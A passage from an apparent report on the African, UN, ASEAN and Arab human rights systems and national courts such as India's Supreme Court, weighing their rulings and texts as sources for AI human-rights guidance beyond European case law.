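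In 2025 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights sent the UN Secretary-General its views on military AI, citing Resolution 473. Its resolution on Africa's 2026 elections warned about AI and disinformation, according to CIPESA's *A Fresh Continental Resolution Flags Rising Repression* (2026). The digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative plans to raise the slow pace of AI policy in Africa at the Commission's session in Dakar, which opens on 12 October 2026, according to MyJoyOnline's *Paradigm Initiative steps up calls over digital rights, internet freedom in Africa*.

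These documents address governments, and none of them is a ruling on a complaint about AI. A developer could take a few design rules from them, such as explaining decisions to the people affected. They offer much less help with how a model should answer questions on topics like defamation or religious dress. Resolution 473 lists privacy among the rights under the Charter, but the treaty text does not mention it, as the foreword to Almutawa and Magliveras points out. The Commission recognised a right to privacy in its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, so a model would need that declaration as well as the treaty and the rulings.

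### Delay, compliance and access to the Court

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights took five years and seven months to decide *SERAC*. It received the complaint in March 1996 and accepted it that October, then postponed its decision at nine sessions in a row, once for lack of time. Its letter telling the complainants that they had won, *Communication 155/96* (2002), is dated seven months after the decision. *Purohit* took just over two years.

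Resources explain much of this. In 2005, according to Heyns and colleagues, the Commission had 22 permanent staff, seven of them legal officers, while about 350 people worked in the Strasbourg Court's registry. Each year the Commission held two regular two-week sessions and decided about ten cases. It now meets for longer, and its first public session of 2026 lasted almost four weeks, but delays persist. Touray's *Banjul Summit confronts widening abuses across Africa* reports that at that session the lawyer Musa Kika complained of cases that had stalled for five to ten years. Because rulings are slow, an AI model may learn the European reading of a new problem long before the African one is available.

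The Commission needs the African Union's permission to publish, so the governments that a ruling criticises have a part in deciding when anyone can read it. Until then, Article 59 of the Charter keeps the Commission's work on complaints confidential. The Commission has usually published its rulings in its activity reports. *SERAC*, for example, was published as an annex to the fifteenth report (African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, *The Social and Economic Rights Action Center*, 2001).

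Compliance has been poor in both cases. *Social and Economic Rights Action Centre (SERAC)* (Smis and Bello, 2021), written two decades after that ruling, refers in its subtitle to a "continued implementation gap". The Gambia, which hosts the Commission's headquarters, had not amended the Lunatics Detention Act when Wachira (2018) examined the effects of *Purohit*. Wachira took this as a sign that the government gave little weight to the Commission's recommendations. In February 2024 the head of the national mental health programme said the Act was still in use, Dalliah reported on the Gambian news site Gainako.

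Weak compliance does not make a reading of a right wrong, and a model can still explain what the Charter requires. But a patient in Banjul who asks what to expect from a complaint needs to know that the government ignored the last successful one for at least two decades. Compliance also matters to anyone who thinks an interpretation gains authority from the consent of states in the region, because a ruling that the losing state has disregarded is weaker evidence of consent than one that led it to change its law.

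Fewer people can apply directly to the African Court than a few years ago because five states have withdrawn their permission for such applications: Rwanda in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in March 2025. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew its permission days after the Court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant against Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who wanted to run for president. Rwanda withdrew while the Court was considering a case by the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire.

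As of April 2025, the seven states whose declarations still allowed direct access to the Court were Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger. Together they have about 135 million people, or 9 percent of Africa's population. The foreword to Almutawa and Magliveras gives the small number of these declarations as one reason for the Court's "modest impact to date".

The Court has ruled that a withdrawal takes effect after a year, so Tunisia's took effect only in March 2026. It has also ruled that a withdrawal does not affect cases already before it, so it still has cases against states that have withdrawn. Its session in August and September 2026 included one against Côte d'Ivoire, according to allAfrica's *African Court Clears 29 Human Rights Cases*. The Court delivered six rulings at that session and carried out 14 reviews of whether states had complied with earlier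 ones. As the older cases run out, new African rulings will come increasingly from the Commission.

### Finding and reading the rulings

The main rulings are free to read on the websites of the Commission, the legal database AfricanLII, and the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa, a Banjul organisation with a searchable case-law site. A developer could therefore already load them into a retrieval system. In May 2026 the Commission invited bids for an electronic case management system, and its website lists the invitation beside its *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026).

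Language is a bigger problem. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights offers its website in English, French, Arabic, Kiswahili and Portuguese, but the Portuguese page for *SERAC*, the Kiswahili page for *Purohit* and the Arabic page for Resolution 473 all have English text. A program that collected these pages and identified their language from the web address would mislabel the English text as Portuguese, Kiswahili or Arabic, and people who read only those languages couldn't read them.

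French versions exist but do not always match the English. The French version of *Purohit and Moore / Gambie*, a ruling by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, opens by describing one complainant, where the English has two. An editor's note in *SERAC* reports that an earlier ruling against Zaire has 64 paragraphs in French and 48 in English. *SERAC* cites paragraph 53 of that ruling, which does not exist in the English version. It also refers to a third subsection of Article 16, which has only two. A lawyer would notice these errors and work around them. A system that splits rulings into paragraphs and checks citations automatically could reject a genuine African precedent as invented, so someone needs to edit these texts by hand before a developer relies on them.

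## What the UN treaty bodies add

African rulings can offset a European skew only where the African Charter applies. For people in India, Indonesia or Iran, the obvious alternative is the UN. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has 175 parties, on every continent. Article 31 requires them to consider geographical balance and the representation of different civilisations and legal systems when they elect the Human Rights Committee, and no country can hold more than one of its 18 seats. The Committee also rejects the Strasbourg Court's margin of appreciation, so it does not simply repeat European law. On this view, a developer need not balance one region's court against another's, because the treaty bodies already represent all regions.

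The argument works better for the Committee's General Comments and country reviews, which cover every party, than for its rulings on complaints. The Committee can rule on a complaint only if the state has joined the Optional Protocol, and most Asian governments have not.

### Which states accept complaints

The table sorts UN member states by region, using the Dutch Treaty Database's list of parties to the *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, which gives the date each state joined or left.

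| Region | States that accept complaints | Largest states that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe, including Türkiye, Cyprus and the Caucasus | 43 of 46 | United Kingdom |
| Africa | 36 of 54 | Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt |
| Americas | 23 of 35 | United States |
| Rest of Asia | 11 of 42 | India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Japan |
| Oceania | 2 of 14 | Papua New Guinea |
| Russia and Belarus | 1 of 2 | Belarus |

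Complaints to the Committee are most widely available in Europe, which already has the busiest human rights court. The 11 Asian states that accept them are Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, the Maldives, Mongolia, Nepal, the Philippines, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Together they have about 300 million people, or 6 to 7 percent of the 4.7 billion Asians without a regional court. The Philippines is the only Southeast Asian state to have joined the protocol that allows these complaints. Cambodia signed it in 2004 but has not ratified it, according to the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore.

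In the Middle East, only Türkiye and Cyprus accept complaints, and their people can already go to the European Court of Human Rights. Israel, Iran and the Arab states east of Suez do not accept them. The six Arab League members that do are all in Africa.

The Protocol does cover a few countries outside the regional systems. Morocco, which has not ratified the African Charter, joined the Protocol in 2022. Russians can no longer bring complaints about new events to the Strasbourg Court, but they can still complain to the Committee because Russia remains a party to the Protocol. Australians and New Zealanders, who have no regional court, can also complain to the Committee. Other treaty bodies have their own complaints procedures, and different states accept each one. Bangladesh and Thailand, for example, accept complaints about discrimination against women.

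Governments can also leave. Jamaica left in 1998 and Trinidad and Tobago in 2000, after prisoners on death row had sent the Committee many complaints. Guyana withdrew and rejoined in 1999, with a reservation that stopped people sentenced to death from complaining about their cases. Seven states, all European, objected to the reservation. Belarus left in February 2023, but Morocco has joined since 2021, so the total is still 116, as it was that year.

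The UN Treaty Collection's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* reproduces reservations by at least 17 Council of Europe states, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, that stop the Committee from considering a matter another international body has already examined. Someone who loses a case against France in Strasbourg therefore can't try again with the Committee, though they could have gone there first.

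### Whose cases become Views

The Committee decided 72 complaints on the merits in the two sessions covered by its latest annual report, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). In 2025 the Strasbourg Court delivered about 13 judgments for each of those complaints, or about four excluding judgments by its three-judge committees. A developer who simply pooled the two bodies' rulings would still get a mostly European collection.

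The Committee found a violation in 71 of the 72 complaints, an even higher rate than Strasbourg's. It declared another 16 inadmissible in the same period.

The mix of respondent states in the Committee's Views has changed with politics and with which states stay in the system. Uruguay's military government was the respondent in most of the earliest Views, and many from the 1990s decided complaints by Jamaican prisoners on death row. Belarus was one of the most frequent respondents in the 2010s, often in cases about protests and leaflets. In March 2026 the Committee checked what Australia, Finland, the Maldives, Nepal, Spain and Sweden had done about 14 earlier Views.

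A retrieval system loaded with every Asian case would contain material on South Korean national security law, disappearances in Nepal and press freedom in Central Asia, but no cases against India, Pakistan, Japan or Indonesia.

### What reaches every party

Country reviews do not require a complaint. A government reports on how it carries out the Covenant, its delegation answers the Committee's questions in public, and the Committee publishes its concerns and recommendations. The 12 delegations in the latest annual report included Viet Nam and Haiti, neither of which accepts complaints. Jamaica's report was on the agenda for the following session, 28 years after the country left the complaints procedure.

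European states are also overrepresented in reviews, though less than in rulings. Six of the 12 states belonged to the Council of Europe, whose members make up about a quarter of the Covenant's parties. Two were Asian. The sample is small, and European governments are probably quicker to submit their reports.

General Comments have the widest reach. They cover roughly 3.1 billion Asians who have no regional court, ten times as many as the complaints procedure covers, because India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Japan have all joined the Covenant. Oman joined in December 2025. China, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Myanmar have not joined, but China has joined the parallel covenant on economic and social rights, so the General Comments of that covenant's committee apply to it.

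The Human Rights Committee has adopted only 37 General Comments in its 50 years, so a developer could read them all. Researchers can also base an answer key on them, and *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* relies mainly on them and the UN treaties.

The treaty bodies lack worked examples from most of the countries they cover. An Indonesian community facing a mine would get the Committee's general tests, illustrated by *Poma Poma*, a ruling about alpaca pastures in Peru.

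The two kinds of document also influence each other. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated Torres Strait Islanders' rights to their culture and family life by doing too little to protect their islands from climate change. It drew on its 2018 General Comment on the right to life, which had linked environmental harm to that right. So a General Comment can shape a later ruling for a region that has no court of its own.

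### Conscientious objectors in South Korea and Armenia

The Committee's decisions in Asian cases sometimes influence Europe. South Korea requires most young men to serve in the military, and for decades its courts imprisoned conscientious objectors. In *Yoon and Choi v. Republic of Korea* (2006), two Jehovah's Witnesses sentenced to 18 months in prison complained that the punishment violated their freedom of conscience and religion under Article 18 of the Covenant.

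The government relied on Article 8 of the Covenant, which bans forced labour but exempts military service and, in countries that recognise conscientious objection, substitute service. It argued that this wording let each state decide whether to recognise conscientious objection, and that exemptions would threaten national security and be unfair to other conscripts. The Committee held that Article 8 neither recognises nor rules out a right to object, and decided the case under Article 18 alone. It found a violation because other countries with conscription offered a civilian alternative and the government had not shown what harm one would do.

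The European Convention has a nearly identical pair of articles, and European bodies had long read them the other way. From 1966 the European Commission of Human Rights took the forced labour article to mean that states could refuse to recognise conscientious objectors. A Chamber of the Strasbourg Court followed that reading in 2009, when it rejected the complaint of Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness whom Armenia had imprisoned. In July 2011 the Grand Chamber reversed the result in *Bayatyan v. Armenia*, by 16 votes to one.

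Durmuş (2025) points out in *How ‘Relevant’ are UN Treaty Body Views for the European Court* that the Grand Chamber's reasons described changes in international law since the old rule and singled out the Committee's interpretation as "the most notable". The Court referred to the two South Korean complaints and the Committee's decision to examine them only under Article 18.

This is real influence, but two things limit how much of it came from Asia. The Committee had already derived a right to object from Article 18 in its General Comment No. 22 of 1993, so South Korea supplied the facts for an existing reading. By 2011, nearly all the Council of Europe's members had also recognised conscientious objection in their own laws. The Grand Chamber relied on those laws too, and might have reached the same result without the Committee.

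South Korea's Constitutional Court still upheld the punishment of objectors in August 2011, less than two months after *Bayatyan*. By 2014 the Committee had found in favour of more than 500 other South Korean objectors, whose complaints it grouped into a handful of decisions. In June 2018 the Constitutional Court held the conscription law unconstitutional because it offered no alternative service, and that November the Supreme Court held that sincere beliefs could justify refusing to serve. Both majorities relied mainly on the South Korean constitution. The Committee's Views gave objectors and sympathetic judges an argument for 12 years, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of domestic campaigning and a growing number of acquittals in lower courts.

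Durmuş gives a second example that began in Central Asia. In *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan* (2011), the Committee held that freedom of expression includes a right to state-held information, and that private individuals who act as watchdogs can claim it. Five years later, in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary*, the Grand Chamber cited the ruling when it recognised a right of access to such information under the European Convention, although the Convention, unlike the Covenant, does not mention a freedom to seek information.

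Durmuş considers such cases exceptional. The Strasbourg Court often lists Views among its "relevant international materials", usually because the facts or the treaty wording are similar, without making clear whether they affected its reasoning. It also openly departs from them. The Committee had found that Portugal violated a man's right to defend himself in court by requiring him to have a lawyer. When the same man brought the issue to the Strasbourg Court, the Grand Chamber ruled for Portugal in *Correia de Matos* (2018) and noted that the two bodies may read almost identical provisions differently.

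The Court upheld France's ban on face coverings in 2014, noting that the Committee had not yet ruled on a blanket ban. A model that learned about Views only from Strasbourg judgments would therefore miss the Committee's 2018 ruling against the ban, and would treat many other Views as background.

### How much weight Views carry

Seven weeks before the Committee decided *Yoon and Choi*, Sri Lanka's Supreme Court rejected the complaints procedure altogether. Nallaratnam Singarasa, a Tamil man, was serving 35 years under an anti-terrorism law based on a confession that he said the security forces had obtained by torture. The Sri Lankan courts had required him to prove it was involuntary. In 2004 the Committee found his trial unfair and called on the government to release or retry him.

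Singarasa then asked the Supreme Court to reconsider his conviction. The court refused in September 2006, holding that the president had exceeded her powers by joining the Optional Protocol in 1997. It reasoned that joining gave a foreign body judicial power over Sri Lankans, which the constitution reserves to Sri Lanka's own institutions. The accession therefore had no legal effect within Sri Lanka.

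Yet Sri Lanka never withdrew, and its declaration accepting the Committee's competence still stands. A Sri Lankan can send the Committee a complaint and win, but the country's highest court has held that the procedure creates no rights under Sri Lankan law. A model that told such a person only what the Covenant requires would leave out these facts, which are the most practical part of the answer.

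Sri Lanka's position is extreme, but milder refusals are common. In March 2026 the Committee reviewed Australia's response in the case of a long-time resident whom Australia had deported to North Macedonia because of his criminal record. The Committee had asked Australia to give him a chance to return and to compensate him, and Australia replied that it disagreed, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts Report on Follow-Up to Views* (2026). Zyberi and Salama (2023), in *The Influence of Politics on the Work of the UN Human Rights*, find that states most resist the committees' General Comments and rulings on complaints. In both, the committees interpret a treaty, which some governments think only the parties can do.

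Some courts, however, have treated the treaty bodies' Views as binding. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court did so with the Views of the committee on discrimination against women, and awarded €600,000 to a mother whose former husband had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit.

The dispute matters less for AI guidance than for litigants, because a developer can use the Committee's reading of "necessary" whether or not governments must follow it. But the dispute weakens any claim that the General Comments rest on governments' consent.

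### How the Committee drafts a General Comment

The Covenant mentions general comments but sets no procedure for writing them, so the committees have developed their own. Usually one member, the rapporteur, writes a draft, the committee discusses it line by line, states and other outsiders comment, and the members adopt a final text after a second reading. States have no vote. Because the committees have few staff, members often rely on scholars and advocacy groups for research, which gives those groups some say in what the text covers.

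General Comment No. 38, on freedom of association, is the latest example. The American organisation ICNL had been working on the subject since 2023 through legal analysis and expert meetings, according to its *General Comment No. 38 on the Right to Freedom of Association* (2023). The Committee formally took up the subject in mid-2025, published a concept note that October and gave contributors about seven weeks to respond.

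The rapporteur, Hélène Tigroudja of France, prepared a draft, and the Committee completed its first reading in March 2026. Comments closed on 30 June. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Human Rights Committee*, governments, UN agencies, regional human rights bodies, unions and advocacy groups could submit them. ECNL's *Strengthening freedom of association* gives October or November 2026 as the expected adoption date.

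Anyone in the world can contribute, but the process favours organisations that can spare lawyers for it. ICNL is based in Washington, and its partner ECNL, which helped to run consultations worldwide, is in The Hague. ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, commented on both the concept note and the draft, according to its *Note on the Draft CCPR General Comment No. 38*. These are only the most visible contributors, and nobody seems to have published a count of submissions by region. A researcher could probably make one, because the UN human rights office usually posts submissions online.

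Some committees seek input from other regions. While preparing a text on gender stereotypes, the committee on discrimination against women held a consultation in Fiji in April 2025 and one in Istanbul for Europe and Central Asia in December 2025, according to the UN human rights office's bulletin *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026).

The treaty bodies' finished texts do not openly rely much on European rulings. *General comment No. 34*, for instance, relies mostly on the Human Rights Committee's own work. European material is more likely to enter indirectly. For example, ODIHR's advice on association draws on Strasbourg case law, and a rapporteur may adopt a suggestion without citing its source.

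The Committee's Views also bring in facts from Europe. In 2026 the Committee ruled that Bulgaria had violated freedom of association by refusing to register an ethnic Macedonian rights group. Scoop's *Bulgaria Violated Freedom Of Association By Denying Registration* reports that Yvonne Donders, a Dutch member of the Committee, linked the pluralism at stake in the case to its work on the draft. The Strasbourg Court has ruled against Bulgaria over similar groups several times since 2001.

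This is a weaker form of European influence than the African Court's borrowing. A rapporteur can ignore a submission, members from other regions can object to it at either reading, and the final text does not give a Strasbourg judgment any special authority.

### Backlog and funding in 2026

A shortage of money at the UN, where governments pay their dues late or not at all, has cut into all of this work. The treaty bodies lost more than 30 percent of their meeting time in 2025, according to UN Geneva (2026). The Human Rights Committee had its October session cancelled, a first in its history (UN Geneva, 2025). It held two sessions in the reporting year instead of three, and both were shorter than usual.

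Several committees, including the Human Rights Committee, have had sessions shortened by a week to a week and a half this year, and 332 state reports were awaiting review in January, according to *UN financial crisis*, a survey by the International Service for Human Rights in Geneva. According to the OHCHR bulletin, 1,604 registered complaints were pending across all the committees that month. Of these, 845 were ready for a decision and needed only meeting time. Another 616 had passed a first screening and were waiting for staff to process them. The committees registered 306 new complaints in 2025.

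The shortage slows decisions on complaints more than it slows General Comments. A committee can prepare a General Comment partly online. In September 2025, after losing its August session, the racial discrimination committee adopted a first draft on reparations at a virtual meeting. The committee on economic and social rights adopted a General Comment on sustainable development the same month. Complaints are harder to speed up because each one needs a file, a legal analysis by the secretariat and time in a session. The backlog therefore delays the worked examples that a model most needs from countries outside the regional courts' jurisdiction.

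Ivan Šimonović, who presented the Human Rights Committee's annual report in March, said that the Committee had run out of ways to make up for its lack of resources and could not fully carry out its mandate without more money.

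## What Asia and the Middle East have without a regional court

For most people in Asia, the UN committees offer General Comments but few rulings about countries like their own. Some people therefore argue that AI guidance for Asia and the Middle East should start with the human rights texts that governments in both regions have adopted and the rights cases that national courts there regularly decide. These governments chose their own texts, whereas no state votes on a General Comment, and a judge in Lahore or Kuwait City knows the society to which a ruling will apply. The African Commission asked for something similar when it called for AI suited to the African context, and researchers have begun to score language models against regional charters. However, the regional texts are a much weaker basis for AI guidance than the national rulings.

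### Why no court exists

Proposals for an Asian court go back decades. According to Askin's *Issues Surrounding the Creation of a Regional Human Rights System*, the Asian Human Rights Commission, a non-governmental organisation in Hong Kong, spent three years drafting an Asian charter. Campaigners adopted it in Kwangju, South Korea, in May 1998. *Transnational Mechanism in Asia* quotes the charter's call for a convention between states that would be "fully consistent with international norms and standards", and for a commission or court that non-governmental organisations could use.

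In 2014 Park Han-Chul, the president of South Korea's Constitutional Court, proposed an Asian court of human rights at a world congress of constitutional judges in Seoul. The judges' closing statement encouraged Asian courts to discuss the idea, but no treaty followed. In *The Venice Commission's Involvement in the Establishment of a Human Rights Protection*, Dürr recommended starting with a few like-minded countries and letting hesitant governments join later, with partial opt-outs but without the power to hold the others back.

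Askin, writing in 1998, expected trouble with money and with the region's thousands of languages and dialects. She also expected many states to resist any outside authority, because some committed or tolerated the abuses that a court would examine. Gunawan stresses Asia's variety of legal traditions, political systems and religions, and Southeast Asian governments' preference for consensus and non-interference.

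Governments' unwillingness to accept outside review explains more of the lack of a regional court in Asia and the Middle East than the diversity of their countries does. The Strasbourg Court covers countries as different as Iceland and Azerbaijan, and the African Charter covers nearly a whole continent of mixed legal systems. Arab states share an official language and much of their legal heritage, yet they have no working regional court.

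Gunawan focuses more on the consequences of having no regional court than on the causes. In Europe, Africa and the Americas, a person who has lost in the national courts may be able to turn to a regional human rights body. In most of Asia, the state accused of the violation makes the last binding decision. Other international channels are scattered and narrow. UN rapporteurs can document abuses but cannot order a remedy. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for only the gravest crimes, which does not help someone jailed for a Facebook post. It has issued warrants for Taliban leaders, and the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte faces proceedings there.

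Gunawan also argues that governments find it easier to present dissent as disorder when the Covenant has no common interpreter, and this claim matters most for AI guidance. The Covenant allows restrictions on speech and assembly only if they are necessary, but each country's courts decide what counts as necessary under its own laws on security, blasphemy or cybercrime. She points to prosecutions of protesters in Indonesia, prison terms for environmental activists in Cambodia and convictions for insulting the monarchy in Thailand.

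A model asked about Thailand's royal insult law has no ruling from an Asian regional court to draw on. However, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* criticises such laws and says that penalties should not be harsher because of who was insulted. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in *Otegi Mondragon v. Spain* (2011), about a politician convicted of insulting the Spanish king. An answer based on European case law would therefore serve a Thai user fairly well on this question.

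### The ASEAN Declaration

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) created its Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights in 2009. Governments appoint its members, who decide by consensus. The Commission drafted the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, which ASEAN's then ten member governments adopted in November 2012. The Declaration is not binding and nobody can bring a complaint under it, so after 14 years there are no rulings under it.

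The ASEAN Declaration affirms all the civil and political rights in the Universal Declaration and adds rights to safe drinking water, sanitation, a clean environment, development and peace. The dispute is over its opening general principles. Principle 6 requires people to balance their rights against their duties. Under Principle 7, rights are universal, but their realisation "must be considered in the regional and national context". Principle 8 allows limits on grounds that include national security and public morality, with no exception for rights such as freedom from torture. The ASEAN Declaration's list of rights also leaves out a general freedom of association.

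Shortly before ASEAN adopted its Human Rights Declaration, civil society groups asked governments to send the draft back. They accused the drafters of attacking principles that had stood for more than six decades (HRonlinePH, *Civil society rejects flawed ASEAN Human Rights Declaration*, 2012).

ASEAN governments can partly defend the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration by pointing to the Universal Declaration of 1948, which also mentions duties to the community and has a general clause allowing limits on rights for morality, public order and general welfare. But the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights replaced that clause with separate tests for particular rights, and it allows no exception to the ban on torture. When ASEAN leaders adopted their declaration, they also issued a statement promising to implement it in line with the Universal Declaration and the human rights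 treaties they had joined. A developer who loaded the ASEAN declaration into a database without that statement would leave out its main safeguard.

*Transnational Mechanism in Asia* criticises the lack of public consultation but credits the governments with a first regional vocabulary of rights. The ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights has since promoted further declarations, including one on the right to a healthy environment. None of this explains how to balance a right against a duty. If an Indonesian protester asked an AI system where that balance lies, it would have to invent the answer.

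### The Arab Charter

The League of Arab States, which has 22 members, adopted its first human rights charter in 1994, but no state ratified it. The League adopted a revised version in 2004, which took effect in 2008. *Human rights law at the hands of the powerful* (Fahmy, 2025) lists 18 parties as of September 2024, all the members except Djibouti, Morocco, Somalia and Tunisia. The League still listed 18 in August 2026.

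The League of Arab States' *Arab Charter on Human Rights* (2004) is a binding treaty that lists many rights. Critics object mainly to the clauses in this table.

| Arab Charter | What it provides | UN position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 2(3) | Condemns "racism, Zionism and foreign occupation" together | In 1991 the General Assembly revoked its 1975 resolution calling Zionism a form of racism |
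| Article 3(3) | Equality of men and women within "the positive discrimination established in favour of women by the Islamic Shariah" | The Covenant guarantees equal rights without reference to religious law |
| Article 7(1) | No death sentence under the age of 18 "unless otherwise stipulated in the laws in force" | The Covenant bans death sentences for crimes committed under 18 |
| Article 30(1) | Freedom of thought and religion, with restrictions "provided for by law" | States may limit how people manifest a belief, but not the belief itself |
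| Article 32(2) | Expression "in conformity with the fundamental values of society" | Restrictions must be necessary for one of the aims listed in the Covenant |
| Articles 24 and 36 | Assembly, association and social security for citizens | These rights also belong to foreign residents |

Restricting rights to citizens may affect the most people. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners are the great majority of residents. A Nepali construction worker there who asked a model about protesting over unpaid wages would learn that Article 24 of the Arab Charter on Human Rights reserves the right of assembly for citizens.

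Leila Zerrougui, an Algerian jurist, headed the five Arab experts who prepared a draft in December 2003 under an agreement between the League and the UN human rights office. According to Fahmy, she has said that they refused to limit the draft to what every government would accept, since any state was free not to ratify. Their text barred states from suspending fundamental rights in emergencies, and more than 40 Arab non-governmental organisations supported it. The experts left the preamble's clause on Zionism unchanged because revising it would have drawn them into "unsolvable polemics", but they warned the League that it conflicted with international standards. A commission of government delegates then added references to domestic law and, in several articles, replaced "person" with "national".

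Zerrougui is therefore mostly defending the experts' draft. She saw significant improvements over the 1994 text, but conceded that the adopted version still had ambiguous provisions. *The Arab Charter on Human Rights*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, records that Louise Arbour, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, welcomed the seventh ratification, which brought the Charter into force, but repeated her office's concerns. In 2012 the League's own secretary-general, Nabil Elaraby, accepted that the Charter fell short of international standards, but nobody has revised it since.

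Part of the experts' work survives in Article 4 of the Arab Charter, which bars governments from suspending the right to a fair trial during an emergency. On this point, the Arab and African charters both protect people better than the European Convention.

The other safeguard is Article 43, which bars anyone from interpreting the Charter as reducing rights protected by national law or by the human rights treaties that a state has joined. Suppose a Jordanian and a Saudi each ask whether the state may punish an insult to religion. Article 32 suggests that it may in both cases. *General comment No. 34* treats blasphemy laws as incompatible with the Covenant unless the speech amounts to incitement. Jordan has joined the Covenant, so under Article 43 the stricter UN rule still protects the Jordanian. Saudi Arabia has not joined, so the Saudi has only the Charter and national law.

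The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient than the UN Committee toward states that punish insults to religion. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), it accepted a woman's conviction for disparaging the Prophet Muhammad. A skew toward European rulings would therefore move the Jordanian's answer closer to the Arab Charter and away from the UN position.

The Charter's supervisory body, the Arab Human Rights Committee, has seven members elected by the states. It examines a report from each government every three years and publishes recommendations, but does not take complaints. It also hears from other sources, such as Oman's national human rights commission, which sent it a report alongside the government's own, according to Oman Observer's *Arab Chapter praises efforts of Oman Human Rights Commission* (2026). In August 2026 the League called the states together to discuss guidelines on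 the rule that limits each country to one member and each member to one re-election, as Sada El-Balad's *الجامعة العربية تبحث تطوير آليات الميثاق العربي لحقوق الإنسان* (2026) reported.

### The Arab Court that has not opened

The king of Bahrain proposed an Arab human rights court in November 2011, while his government was being criticised for crushing protests at home. A study by Arab legal experts recommended that the court hear cases from individual victims and civil society organisations. The statute that the Arab League approved in September 2014 largely ignored this recommendation. It allows only states to sue, although a state may choose to let accredited organisations bring cases on behalf of its citizens.

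The International Commission of Jurists (2015), a global organisation of judges and lawyers, criticised the statute in a report. According to Fahmy, it objected that the court could not order urgent measures to protect someone in danger, that witnesses had too little protection, and that Bahrain was a poor choice of host.

The Statute of the Arab Court of Human Rights needs seven ratifications to take effect. Fahmy found one, by Saudi Arabia in 2016, and Almutawa and Magliveras also described the statute as not in force in 2025. No government is known to have announced a ratification since. Even if six more states ratified it, the court would probably issue few rulings, because governments rarely sue each other over human rights. AI developers are therefore unlikely to get an Arab counterpart to Strasbourg's case law.

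### The argument about Asian values

The ASEAN principle about regional context has a precedent in the Bangkok Declaration of 1993. Governments from across Asia, including Iran and several Gulf states, adopted it that spring at a meeting to prepare for the UN's world conference on human rights in Vienna. They accepted that rights are universal, but asked everyone to bear in mind "the significance of national and regional particularities". They also stressed sovereignty and non-interference, opposed making development aid conditional on human rights, and called for exploring a regional human rights arrangement in Asia.

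Officials from Singapore and Malaysia argued that Asian societies put family and community before the individual, and that poor countries need order and growth before a free press. The Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan made a more careful version of this case in *Asia's Different Standard* (1993). He didn't defend torture or slavery, but argued that fewer rights were truly universal than Western governments pretended. He thought much of the rest was still open to debate, and that Asians had as much right as anyone to take part. Critics now make a similar objection to AI guidance built on European rulings.

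Amartya Sen, the Indian economist, replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia has no single set of values. Its traditions include authoritarian thinkers, as Europe's do, but also the emperor Ashoka, who promoted tolerance in the third century BC, and the Mughal emperor Akbar, who defended religious freedom in the 1590s while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Sen found little evidence that repression helps economies grow. He also argued that no substantial famine had occurred in a democracy with a fairly free press, because a government that faces critics and voters has to act.

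The historical examples show that Asia has its own traditions of tolerance, but not that Ashoka would have accepted a proportionality test. Sen thought of universal rights as a modern idea everywhere. His reply works best against the claim that a government can speak for its people's culture, because the people disputing the government's account are usually Asian too. More than 100 Asian non-governmental organisations met in Bangkok at the same time and issued their own declaration, which endorsed cultural pluralism but rejected practices that violate universal rights, including women's rights.

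The 1993 Vienna Declaration reached a compromise that regional particularities matter, but every state must protect all rights whatever its political or cultural system. The ASEAN governments kept the first half in Principle 7 of their own human rights declaration and left out the second. Dürr, in his plan for an Asian court, insisted that nobody should use Asian values to lower the level of protection. A developer who wrote one set of guidance for "Asian users" would have to decide whose view of Asia to follow, and official texts would give only the governments' view.

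### What national courts have decided

National judges have had to answer the same questions in real people's cases. Three rulings show how differently they use foreign law.

**Privacy in India.** In 2012 K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar, the national identity scheme that records fingerprints and iris scans. The government replied that the constitution does not mention privacy and that two older rulings by large benches had denied a right to it. In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that privacy is part of the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21, and of other constitutional freedoms. The lead opinion, by Justice D. Y. Chandrachud for four of the nine, requires any interference with privacy to pass the familiar three-part test of lawfulness, legitimate aim and proportionality.

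The government had also argued that privacy mattered mainly to the well-off, and that the poor needed welfare payments more. Chandrachud rejected this, citing Sen's work on famine. He surveys rulings from Britain, the United States, Canada, South Africa, the Strasbourg Court and the Inter-American Court, and warns that foreign judgments must be read in context. The three-part test still closely resembles the Strasbourg Court's, so a model trained on *Puttaswamy* would learn a partly European method from an Indian court, as it would from the African Court's fair trial cases. In 2018 a smaller bench applied the ruling to Aadhaar and upheld most of the scheme, but stopped private companies from demanding the number under it.

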